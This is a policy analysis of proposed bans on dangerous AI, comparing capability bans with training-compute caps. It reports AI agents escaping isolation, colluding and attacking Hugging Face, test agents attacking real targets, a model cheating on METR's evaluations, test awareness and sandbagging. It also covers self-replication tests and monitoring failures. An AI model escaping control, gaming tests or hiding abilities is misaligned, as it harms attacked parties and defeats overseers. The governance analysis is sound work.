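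Another problem with banning systems *able* to break out is that escape depends on how secure the containment is. A model that gets out of a badly configured program might never get out of a computer with no network connection, so the regulator would have to specify a standard test environment. It would also have to decide what counts as one system. According to IFP, several copies of OpenAI's models worked together in the July escape and took over one of the company's computing clusters. Perhaps no single copy could have done it.

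Superintelligence is the hardest of these to define. A press release from Bernie Sanders's Senate office refers to AI that surpasses human intelligence, and in it Sanders says he wants to ban "systems that humanity cannot fully control". The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face arguably fit that description, though few people would call them superintelligent. The bill's summary instead covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders announced the bill on the day OpenAI released Astra, which Greg Brockman, the company's president, said could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If the bill had been law, a prosecutor could have used Brockman's remark as evidence that Astra was illegal under the summary's wording.

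The result also depends on which people the AI has to beat. Suppose a regulator tests a system on 100 tasks, and it beats the average adult at 80 of them, the average professional at 55 and the best person in the world at 12. The system would probably be illegal if "human performance" meant the average adult's, but it would be legal under the Future of Life Institute's statement, which describes AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The regulator could also change the result by counting mathematics as ten tasks instead of one.

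The summary also covers a system that someone could "easily" modify to reach that level, but it doesn't define "easily", which could mean an afternoon's work or a month's. It includes a separate definition for systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. That definition avoids comparisons with people, but no one could safely run a full test of whether a system meets it, and a good propaganda tool might be said to undermine a government.

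Vague laws can still work. American antitrust law has forbidden companies to "monopolize" since 1890, and courts have spent more than a century working out what that means. A regulator could publish a list of tests, and companies that feared prosecution would avoid borderline work. But antitrust judges can break up a monopoly years after it forms. By the campaigners' own account, there may be no second chance with a superintelligence, so the courts would have to decide the first case correctly.

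Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that it would be hard to tell benign AI from dangerous AI when checking compliance with a treaty. A compute cap avoids this problem because it doesn't require telling them apart.

### What counts as an operation

A FLOP count is much closer to something an inspector can look up, but there is no standard way to measure a model's training compute. Heim and Koessler say the exact method isn't critical because the amount used for pre-training grows so quickly. A factor-of-two difference between methods is only about six months of growth. That reasoning works for a reporting threshold, but under a cap, a developer whose run comes to 6 × 10^26 FLOP by one method and 1.2 × 10^27 by another needs to know whether the run would be legal.

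Reinforcement learning is now the largest source of ambiguity about which compute to count. In one common form, a model makes many attempts at a programming problem, ordinary processors run the code it writes, a second model grades the answers, and the developer adjusts the first model's parameters. A regulator could count only the compute used for the adjustment, include the attempts, or also include the grading and running the code. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Heim and Koessler's method, which counts only pre-training, would therefore give about half the total for such a model.

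Synthetic data, meaning training examples that an AI model writes, raises similar questions. The recital to the EU's AI Act counts the compute used to generate the data, but doesn't clearly count the compute used to train the model that wrote it. Aguirre's accounting would count both. If a company uses the same synthetic textbook to train ten models, lawmakers have to decide whether to count all of the textbook's compute towards each model or only a tenth. A developer may also buy data from a supplier who won't say how much compute went into it, or may not realise that an AI wrote the data.

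Merging makes it unclear who has broken the law. Developers can sometimes combine several fine-tuned versions of one model by averaging their parameters, which takes very little computation. Suppose a laboratory trains a new model with 8 × 10^23 FLOP, below MIRI's cap. Five other groups each fine-tune it with 5 × 10^22 FLOP, and a student averages the results. The computation behind the merged model comes to

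8 × 10^23 + 5 × (0.5 × 10^23) = 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is just over the cap. The student may have done the averaging on a laptop in a few minutes. If the law counts the total, she has broken it, perhaps without knowing the other figures. If it counts each training run separately, anyone can go past the cap by dividing the work.

Even the unit of compute needs careful definition. Heim and Koessler note that most training uses floating-point arithmetic but that this could change. President Biden's order also covered integer operations, whereas the EU's law refers only to floating-point ones, so a developer who moved to integer arithmetic might escape the EU's threshold. Drafters would also have to say whether an operation on short, imprecise numbers counts the same as one on long, precise numbers, since chips process short numbers much faster.

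Drafters could settle most of these questions with an annex of counting rules, much as tax law defines what counts as income. The rules would be somewhat arbitrary and companies would look for gaps in them, but applying them wouldn't require anyone to decide what is dangerous or whether an engineer really thought about an experiment. The cap is easier to define than any of the capability bans.

### Which models the caps would cover

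Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute from the number of chips, their speed, how long they ran and how much of that speed the developer achieved. According to details that leaked in 2023, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, at roughly a third of their top speed. This gives

25,000 × 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 8.2 × 10^6 s × 0.33 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP,

in line with Epoch AI's estimate. OpenAI has never confirmed it. In the table below, the figures for GPT-3 and Llama 3.1 come from their developers and the others are outside estimates, rounded.

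| Model | Training compute | Compared with a cap of 10^24 | Compared with a cap of 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | About a third of it | 0.03% of it |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 20 times over | 2% of it |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 4 × 10^25 FLOP | 40 times over | 4% of it |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3 times over | 0.3% of it |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 500 times over | Half of it |
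| Leading closed models of 2026 | No reliable public estimate | Almost certainly over | Unknown |

MIRI's cap would allow a new model on the scale of GPT-3 but not one on the scale of GPT-4, which is now more than three years old. Aguirre's cap would have allowed every model for which the table gives a figure.

In March 2025, Aguirre believed his cap would outlaw no existing model, but that may no longer be true. If training compute had kept growing fourfold a year from Grok 4's level in July 2025, it would have reached 10^27 FLOP around January 2026 and 2 × 10^27 by July 2026, though companies may have put their compute into other things. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the training compute for Astra or Mythos, so a legislator voting on the cap today couldn't find out whether it would stop the next model, ban the current one or affect nobody for another year. A duty to report training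 compute, with an agreed way of counting it, would let legislators find this out before choosing a number.

Each rule would forbid some harmless things and allow some dangerous ones:

| Rule | What it catches wrongly | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI may not write training code | A student whose assistant repairs a small training script | A hand-written program that finds better model designs |
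| AI may not choose experiments | Routine searches for good training settings | Experiments that a person approves without judging them |
| AI may not run the whole research cycle | A classroom project that automatically trains tiny models | A laboratory that automates all but one step |
| AI may not speed up progress past a set factor | A company that progresses faster because it bought more chips | A fully automated laboratory that progresses at the usual rate |
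| No autonomous replication | Cloud software that adds copies at busy times | A system that pays a person to copy it |
| No breakout | A harmless program on a badly configured network | A dangerous system that its operator never confined |
| No superintelligence | An office assistant that matches average people at many tasks, if the test is "match or exceed" | A system that far surpasses people only at hacking or biology |
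| No training above 10^24 FLOP | A harmless new model on the scale of GPT-4 | Dangerous uses of models that already exist |
| No training above 10^27 FLOP | A very large model with no dangerous abilities | A dangerous model on the scale of Grok 4 |

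## Can a banned capability be found before the model exists?

The main objection to capability bans is that inspectors have nothing to test until a developer has trained a model, and by then the banned system might already exist. This would hold even if a legislature had settled its definitions and banned, for example, any AI system able to copy itself to other computers and keep running there.

A compute cap is easier than a capability ban to enforce before a violation occurs. An inspector can see that a training run has used 70% of its permitted compute and stop it while the model is still legal, but has no comparable way to measure how close a model is to being able to copy itself.

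### From training run to deletion order

A hypothetical company begins a large training run in January. Its engineers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's current parameters. In March, testers give one checkpoint a set of replication tasks, and it fails them all. Pre-training ends in April. The company spends the next two months on reinforcement learning and connects the model to software tools. In June the finished model completes the tasks, and the regulator orders the company to delete it.

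The March result was correct, but the model gained the ability afterwards. Nobody can say when, because the testers looked at only one of many checkpoints. Testing more would take time, chips and staff, and a checkpoint fresh from pre-training is a poor guide to what the finished model can do. Heim and Koessler attribute a fivefold to twentyfold gain to fine-tuning and similar improvements, equivalent to about two to four doublings of training compute. Even a developer that tested at every doubling could get a clean result on the last test and still finish with a much more capable model.

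The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models, often before their release. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model completed 16.

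AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of the same model. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and also solved a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. No model had solved Cooling Tower before. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck, but luck is a less likely explanation for the Cooling Tower result. A regulator who cleared the model based on the first test would have evaluated a weaker version than the one Anthropic later had.

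Small numbers of attempts can also hide an ability completely. AISI usually gives a model ten attempts at each task. If a model succeeds one time in ten, the chance that it fails every attempt is

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35,

so about a third of such tests would find nothing. Testers would need 29 attempts to bring that chance below 5%. Missing a one-in-ten ability might not matter if the model only ever had one try. But a company can run thousands of copies, and if each of them tried once, hundreds would succeed.

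### Testing for self-replication

AISI's self-replication tests are the closest to one of the proposed bans. They divide self-replication into stages, in which a model has to obtain its own parameters, acquire computers, install itself on them and stay there. One task is to pass the identity checks that financial services require, and another is to buy computing power from a cloud provider. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of these tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

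This fast progress doesn't mean that those models could copy themselves across the internet. They did best at the early stages, such as getting money and computers, and struggled to install themselves and stay running. The tasks were also simplified, and in a real attempt a model would have to complete them all in sequence without anyone noticing. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory.

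According to AISI, a model that fails tests of the parts probably can't do the whole task, so failure is useful evidence for a safety case, but passing every test doesn't prove that a model could put the parts together. These tests suit a regulator who requires developers to show that a model is safe, as ControlAI proposes, because a score of 60% is reason enough to refuse permission. A prosecutor who had to prove that the model could replicate would have a much weaker case with the same score.

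A model's failure on a test is good evidence that it lacks an ability only if the testers got the best out of it. AISI admits that it may underestimate what models can do, since it often can't fine-tune them, doesn't give them as much computation as they could use, and doesn't always build scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools or break a problem into steps. In late 2024, scaffolding raised the average success rate on SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, by almost 40%. Customers may build better scaffolding after release than the testers had, so a model that was legal in the laboratory could gain a banned ability without further training.

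### When the tests run out

In 2026 AISI built a harder simulated network, Zero Energy. Unlike in earlier tests, it did not plant a route through the network's defences. The network took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and a model solved it the first time AISI used the network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. All three had their safeguards against hacking switched off.

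Some of the test conditions favoured the models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that no human defenders were watching, one Windows security feature was off, and a mistake in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But the test may also have understated their abilities. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost only $168, and a larger budget, better scaffolding or human guidance could have improved the results.

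A test that a model passes every time shows only a lower bound on the model's ability. If a law banned hacking ability well beyond what Zero Energy requires, AISI couldn't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra was just short of the limit or far past it without building a harder test. Each new test takes five months to build, so the testers could easily fall behind.

METR (2026) ran into a similar problem in June when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. This is the length of task, judged by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task prohibited, and METR detected more cheating from it than from any other public model it had tested in the same way. The result depended almost entirely on what METR did with those attempts:

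| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, the usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than 20. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is wide because excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. If a law banned models with a time horizon above 40 hours, or one working week, Sol would be legal under the first method and illegal under the other two.

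METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other test scores from OpenAI. This judgement seems sensible, but it would be difficult to base a criminal charge or an acquittal on it. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement that let OpenAI block conclusions based on confidential information. METR said OpenAI didn't change the conclusions, but warned the public against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

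### Models that recognise a test

A test can also mislead if a model behaves differently when it thinks someone is testing it. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written rules against covert behaviour before acting. In their test scenarios, o3 secretly broke a rule or withheld information in 13% of cases before the training and 0.4% after it. For o4-mini, the rate fell from 8.7% to 0.3%.

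But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. The researchers found that this awareness reduced covert behaviour, and that models unaware of a test behaved worse. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models suspecting that they were being watched, and the headline figures don't show how much.

This matters most for rules about conduct, such as a ban on deceiving regulators. Tests of ability face a related danger, sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly. AISI found that models can sandbag when instructed to. It also searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests for unprompted sandbagging and found no model reasoning about an intention to underperform. In a few cases, models noticed they were being tested and acted differently.

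The search would have missed a model that didn't write down its intention. AISI's methods for detecting sandbagging also became less accurate when AISI moved from small models to a larger one with a more complicated task. The models it searched dated from 2025 or earlier, and in June 2026 METR reported that Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation. So far, the evidence that testers fail to draw out everything a model can do is much stronger than the evidence that models hide their abilities. A regulator would have to watch for both, since a low score looks the same in either case.

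### The breakout at OpenAI

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how late a developer can discover a banned ability. OpenAI had already trained the models that escaped, and it did not immediately notice the escape.

The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's August report says the company found on 20 July, four days after the disclosure, that its own agents, running in a test, were probably responsible. METR investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

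Under a ban on systems able to break out, OpenAI could have been in breach for weeks or months before July. Less than a month before OpenAI traced the attack, METR was reassured that the company's extensive monitoring of its internal models was catching undesirable behaviour. It did catch some, but it didn't catch this attack in time.

Anthropic's breaches took longer to come to light. Anadolu Agency reported that they happened in tests dating back to April, and Anthropic disclosed them at the end of July. AISI then found a similar problem in its own tests. Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had attacked real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they would have a real attacker's tools (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*,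 2026). In a small number of runs, the agents used that access against real targets.

Regulators who test for breakout face a trade-off that is hard to avoid, because a realistic test gives a model more opportunity to do harm and a tightly closed one reveals less of what it can do. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests in August, tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. It resumed most of its testing around the end of September. If a capability ban had been in force, the regulator would have had to decide whether companies should stop training during the pause or continue without the tests.

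According to IFP, neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law would have required OpenAI to report the July attack. One bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would give developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. Another, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would cover an internal model that had, without prompting, "demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research. These bills would shorten the time between a company's discovery and the government's, but they wouldn't help the company make the discovery sooner.

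### Why a late discovery is hard to undo

In *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), MIRI researcher Peter Barnett considers how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI. He treats the creation of a dangerous model as one of the steps that are almost impossible to reverse.

His argument starts from the fact that training a model takes far more chips than running it. A leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a few connected chips can run a copy. If one copy needs eight chips, a developer that trained its model on 10,000 could immediately run 1,250 copies on the same hardware. If the model could do AI research, those copies could start looking for better methods without another large training run. Governments that had relied on finding large clusters would then have to control small ones too, which is much harder.

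The model is also easy to copy. The parameters of the best freely available models take up about a terabyte, which is small enough for a portable drive. Over an ordinary fast connection of one gigabit a second, the transfer would take

8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^9 bits per second = 8,000 seconds,

or a little over two hours. Training itself spreads copies around, because engineers run many instances of the model on different chips and save checkpoints along the way. A deletion order would therefore have to cover dozens or hundreds of files, any of which someone might already have copied.

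A company or government also can't prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy of a model's parameters. Inspectors can watch someone erase a drive, but they can't show that no other copy exists. Barnett doubts that tamper-proof records of the whole training run would be enough, since someone might be able to extract the parameters directly from the hardware, which would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider. He calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem". He thinks the discovery of a dangerous model should at least lead governments to monitor what the developer runs and watch for attempts to smuggle the parameters out, though even that might come too late.

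A deletion order is pointless once a model's parameters are public. AISI estimates that freely available models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months, so a dangerous ability that a regulator finds in a closed model in January might be free to download by September. If a model could also copy itself and resist being shut down, governments might have to consider extreme measures. Barnett cites a RAND report that examined high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the global internet. Even these measures might fail, partly because some data centres have shielding.

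Barnett's argument is strongest for treaties, where each country has to convince a suspicious rival. A national regulator can search a company with a warrant, interview its staff and threaten them with prison, so it might reasonably conclude that a model was gone. How much the remaining doubt matters depends on the model. A single hidden copy of a superintelligence would defeat the purpose of the ban, while governments could probably tolerate a hidden copy of a skilled hacking program, even though it would be a serious criminal problem.

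A compute cap only partly avoids this problem. Barnett's preferred rules, like the MIRI agreement they are based on, would let people keep running existing models, so they would come too late if one of those models is already dangerous. He acknowledges that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so he wants governments to act early.

### Forecasting from smaller models

Supporters of capability bans can reply that a developer could learn roughly what a model will do before training it at full size. The developer could train small versions, test them and extrapolate, as engineers test scale aircraft in a wind tunnel.

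Suppose a company trains one version of a model with 1% of the planned compute and another with 10%. They succeed at 2% and 8% of the replication tasks. If each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the success rate by four, the full model will succeed at 32%. But suppose the second version's true rate is 12%, and the testers underestimated it because they ran only a few dozen attempts. The multiplier is then six, and the forecast for the full model rises to 72%. A small error in an early test could therefore decide whether the company may begin the full training run.

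The small versions would also need the same fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and scaffolding as the final product, or the forecast would leave out much of what makes the product capable. Even then, a skill that improved suddenly would make the forecast wrong.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its Zero Energy test. The mistake shows that well-informed testers with early access to the best models can be badly wrong about the next few months. It doesn't show that extrapolating from small models can't work, because AISI was instead judging how difficult its own test was. Long-term trends have been steadier. They can help a government plan by showing roughly when to start worrying, but they don't settle whether a particular training run will be legal.

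### Stopping at a lower level

A government could instead order companies to stop development well before a model reaches the banned ability. IFP's thresholds for automated AI research are a milder version of this. Barnett thinks governments should act before anyone builds a system that can automate AI research.

The warning level has to be far enough below the banned level that no model can cross both between one test and the next. Zero Energy alone would have given no warning. GPT-5.6 Sol failed it on every attempt, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run it finished. OpenAI released Astra in early September, about ten weeks after METR published its assessment of Sol.

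The easier network, The Last Ones, would have worked much better. Mythos Preview finished it in April, about five months before Astra's release, so a law that required companies to stop once any model had completed it would have applied in time. Regulators would therefore need a series of increasingly difficult tests, with the warning level tied to one that current models are only beginning to pass.

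This approach looks workable for hacking, where testers can build harder and harder networks. It is less promising for general intelligence or AI research, since Barnett finds that benchmarks often miss important abilities and that scores are hard to translate into levels of risk. It also makes the warning level the real limit, because a company that must stop there can't build the harmless models just above it. Companies will fight over that level just as hard as over the original ban. In April 2026, this approach would have meant halting the industry because one model had broken into a small, weakly defended, simulated network. Few governments would have done that before the attack on Hugging Face.

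### A safety case before training

If the regulator required a safety case before a training run, it wouldn't need to catch the ability in a finished model. A developer that couldn't persuade the regulator in advance couldn't start the run. Aguirre's plan includes something similar for AGI.

A narrow system, such as a model trained only on the shapes of proteins, would be easy to defend. The developer of a new general-purpose model could claim that it won't have the banned ability, but AISI's component tests can support that claim only once the model exists, so before training it would depend on a forecast. The developer could instead claim that its barriers would hold even if the model turned out to be dangerous. After July 2026, a regulator would have good reason to doubt that, unless the developer could show what had changed.

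As with ControlAI's safety-case condition, the effect would depend more on what evidence the regulator accepted than on which capability the law named.

The rule would also apply to very small projects unless the law exempted them. A student who trains a tiny model on a laptop can't reasonably be expected to write a safety case first. Lawmakers need a way to decide, before training begins, who must write one.

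### Using compute to choose which runs to examine

Compute is the obvious way to choose which models to inspect, and Heim and Koessler would use it as a filter. They would also allow precautions based on compute alone, as long as the government could lift any that proved unnecessary. This arrangement puts inspectors in place before a dangerous model exists, which a capability test can't do by itself.

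A law could, for example, require developers to register any run above 10^25 FLOP and stop for testing each time the total doubled. A run of 10^27 FLOP would then have six stops, the last at 6.4 × 10^26, and a final test. If each stop took two weeks, the stops would add 12 weeks, within the 60 to 90 days that Amodei would have companies wait before using a new model to improve others. Independent testers would fine-tune each checkpoint and give it good scaffolding, so that the results reflected what the finished model might do. Training would end if a checkpoint reached the warning level.

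Barnett would give governments more ways to monitor the companies, including mandatory reports on capabilities, protection for whistleblowers and possibly resident inspectors like those at American nuclear plants. Inspectors who worked at the company would know about an undisclosed second training run, or an internal model that its engineers were already using. They might also have noticed sooner that hundreds of agents were attacking another company's computers.

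This combination answers much of the objection to capability bans, because a regulator would know about large runs from the start and could stop one before it reached the banned level. It would still miss sudden jumps between stops and gains from better scaffolding after release. Advocates of a cap will add that a government that can't forecast what the next doubling will bring should set a limit that no one may pass. Under either policy, the regulator will know about a dangerous run only if it uses enough compute to cross the registration threshold.

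## How long a compute cap holds as algorithms improve

A cap is a fixed number of FLOP, but the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling. This trend, called algorithmic progress, comes from better architectures, training methods and training data. If new methods cut the compute needed to match last year's model to a third, a developer who stays just under the cap can build a model this year that would have taken three times the cap last year.

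One of the largest algorithmic improvements was the transformer, introduced in 2017 and now the architecture behind nearly all language models. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that switching to it improved models about as much as using 7.2 times as much compute.

### Measuring the rate

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates the average rate from the results of more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. The results measure how well each model predicted the next word in standard collections of text, such as Wikipedia articles. The paper fits a scaling law with an extra term for the year, so that the same amount of compute counts for more in later models. It finds that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of about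 2.7 times a year, usually rounded to three. The estimate covers only pre-training and ends in 2023, so it is best treated as a historical rate.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used newer models and a wider set of tests, putting the scores of 179 models on 38 tests onto a single scale of capability. To isolate the effect of compute, it compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way. Each doubling of compute raised the score by about 0.12 points. At a fixed amount of compute, better methods raised the score of leading models by about 0.3 points a year, roughly the gain from two and a half doublings, or six times as much compute. But the estimate was four times a year using one family of Meta's models and 20 using another, and the full range ran from one to 50.

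Aaron Scher, lead author of MIRI's draft agreement, estimated much higher rates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI Technical Governance Team, 2025). For a series of scores on an index that averages ten tests, he tracked the least compute that had been enough to reach each score, using models from 2023 to 2025. The compute needed fell by a median factor of 16 a year, and by a factor of about 60 in an average that gave more weight to the scores he trusted most. He expected a factor of 20 over the next year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

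Part of the difference is that Scher included gains from reinforcement learning and other work after pre-training. He also measured a different quantity, catch-up progress, which is how quickly other developers can match a capability with less compute once someone has reached it. Their job is easier than the first developer's because they know the capability is achievable and can train on the leading model's outputs.

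The data behind Scher's figures is thin. The rates for individual scores ranged from about 2 to about 30,000 times a year, which Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the 2025 paper, saw as a sign that the method was unreliable. He also noted that developers increasingly tune their models to do well on tests, and that some models may have seen the test questions during training. He first attributed the high figures to two inefficient models, but withdrew this after Scher removed them and still got a median of 16. Shah agreed that three times a year is too low for catch-up progress, and the two made similar forecasts. In September 2025 a DeepSeek model reached a certain score with 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and Shah expected some model to reach it with about 3 × 10^23 a year later, a thirteenfold drop. That year has passed, so his forecast can now be checked.

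Anson Ho, the first author of the other two studies, reviewed this literature in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess was that algorithms improve tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to 50-fold.

### Working out the date

Suppose a dangerous model would take D FLOP to train with today's methods, the cap is C, and better methods divide the required compute by g every year. After t years the model takes D ÷ g^t. The cap stops preventing it when that figure falls to C, which gives

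t = ln(D/C) ÷ ln(g).

Take Aguirre's cap, C = 10^27, and assume that D is 10^29. Nobody knows the real value of D, so this only means that the cap starts with a hundredfold margin. At three times a year,

t = ln(100) ÷ ln(3) = 4.61 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 4.2 years.

| Yearly gain (g) | Where the figure comes from | A cap of 10^27 lasts | A cap of 10^24 lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Low end of a revised range for the 2012–2023 data | 11.4 years | 28 years |
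| 3 | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 4.2 years | 10.5 years |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 2.6 years | 6.4 years |
| 16 | Scher's median | 1.7 years | 4.2 years |
| 60 | Scher's weighted average | 1.1 years | 2.8 years |

The last column shows how much time MIRI's lower cap adds. Making the cap a thousand times stricter adds more than six years if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but less than two if they become 60 times as efficient.

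The results also depend on D, the compute needed to train a dangerous model today. If D is only 10^28 FLOP, Aguirre's cap lasts half as long, and if it is less than 10^27, the cap fails on the first day. Grok 4, trained with roughly half the compute the cap allows, doesn't seem to have been dangerous in the relevant sense, but that is weak evidence of what the same compute would produce with the methods of 2028.

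Scher's high figures probably don't apply to a cap that everyone obeys. They measure how fast others catch up with a capability that already exists, and under such a cap no one would have built the dangerous model for others to copy. The slower rates for leading models are a better guide in that case. If one country secretly broke the cap and its model leaked, the faster rates would apply because everyone else would start catching up.

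### Would the cap slow the research too?

Ho found these estimates odd. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, even though the two designs are fairly similar.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reproduce the gains by experiment. The 2024 estimate implies that methods became 22,000 times more efficient over about a decade, but their small experiments, combined with other published results, accounted for less than a hundredfold gain. Much of the rest seems to come from a few innovations whose benefits grow with compute. According to Ho's account, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16.

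If that pattern holds, some apparent algorithmic progress comes from building bigger models, and a cap would stop that part. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of about 1.6 a year when model size and data are fixed. At that rate, Aguirre's cap would last almost ten years. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reports that the largest past advances also took a lot of compute to develop and test. A cap might therefore make another advance as large as the transformer harder to find.

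There are two reasons not to count on this. First, Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments of at most 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated to 10^23, which is 100,000 times more compute. Second, Ho thinks that better data explains much of the recent progress. Models improved over the year before his review without much growth in training compute, and a compute cap doesn't stop anyone from writing better training examples.

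A cap on each run also lets a company keep all its chips. If it can't use them for one run of 10^28 FLOP, it can use them for a thousand experiments of 10^25, each testing a different way to save compute. The cap would then speed up the algorithmic progress that makes it ineffective. Leahy and Alfour expect a halt on new data centres to have the same effect. MIRI's cap would allow less of this, because no experiment with a new model could exceed 10^24 FLOP.

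### Lowering the cap every year

A government could keep its original margin by dividing the cap by g each year:

| Yearly gain | Cap at the start | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10^27 | 6.7 × 10^26 | 4.4 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 10^27 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^25 |
| 6 | 10^27 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| 60 | 10^27 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^21 |

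If algorithms became six times more efficient each year (g = 6), Aguirre's cap would have to fall to about the scale of DeepSeek-V3's training run within three years to keep limiting the same capabilities. At g = 60, it would have to fall to the scale of GPT-3's in two years. Someone would also have to keep measuring g. A stricter version of the panel that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose might meet every six months, but if g were 60, the compute needed for a given capability would fall almost eightfold between meetings.

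The cluster size that inspectors have to watch falls at the same rate. After three years, Aguirre's threshold of about a thousand H100s for regular permission would have to drop to about 37 chips if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, and to fewer than five if they became six times as efficient. Scher and colleagues warn that if this continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

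A fixed cap would have to start out very strict to last for the 20 years in ControlAI's plan. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a dangerous model that takes 10^29 FLOP to train today would take about 3 × 10^19 in 20 years, which a single H100 can perform in about eight hours. If they became 1.5 times as efficient each year, it would still take 3 × 10^25. So whether a 20-year cap is practical depends mostly on how fast algorithms improve.

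### Restricting the research

This is why MIRI's draft agreement restricts research as well as compute, although its drafters admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". Scher and colleagues worry more about sudden jumps than about steady improvement, which at least gives governments some warning. By the 2024 estimate, the transformer delivered about two years of ordinary progress at once, and an equally large discovery about how to use fine-tuning or inference could make a cap too high overnight. They also worry that approaches other than deep learning, the method behind current models, might need far less compute. Barnett thinks that governments would need at least some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

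The agreement would forbid research that makes general AI more capable, as well as research that makes violations harder to detect, such as better ways to train a model across scattered computers. It would exempt research for specific applications. Inspectors could use the list of approved training methods to spot violations, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. Scher and colleagues compare the ban with existing limits on nuclear and chemical weapons research. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research, which would make the ban easier to enforce.

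The rule is hard to define, though. Suppose a university group finds a way to train a tumour-detection model with half the compute. The same method may well work on a chatbot, so a regulator would have to either suppress a medical advance or let the cap weaken. Work on safety raises the same problem. Reinforcement learning from human feedback was developed partly to make AI do what people want, and it also made chatbots far more useful.

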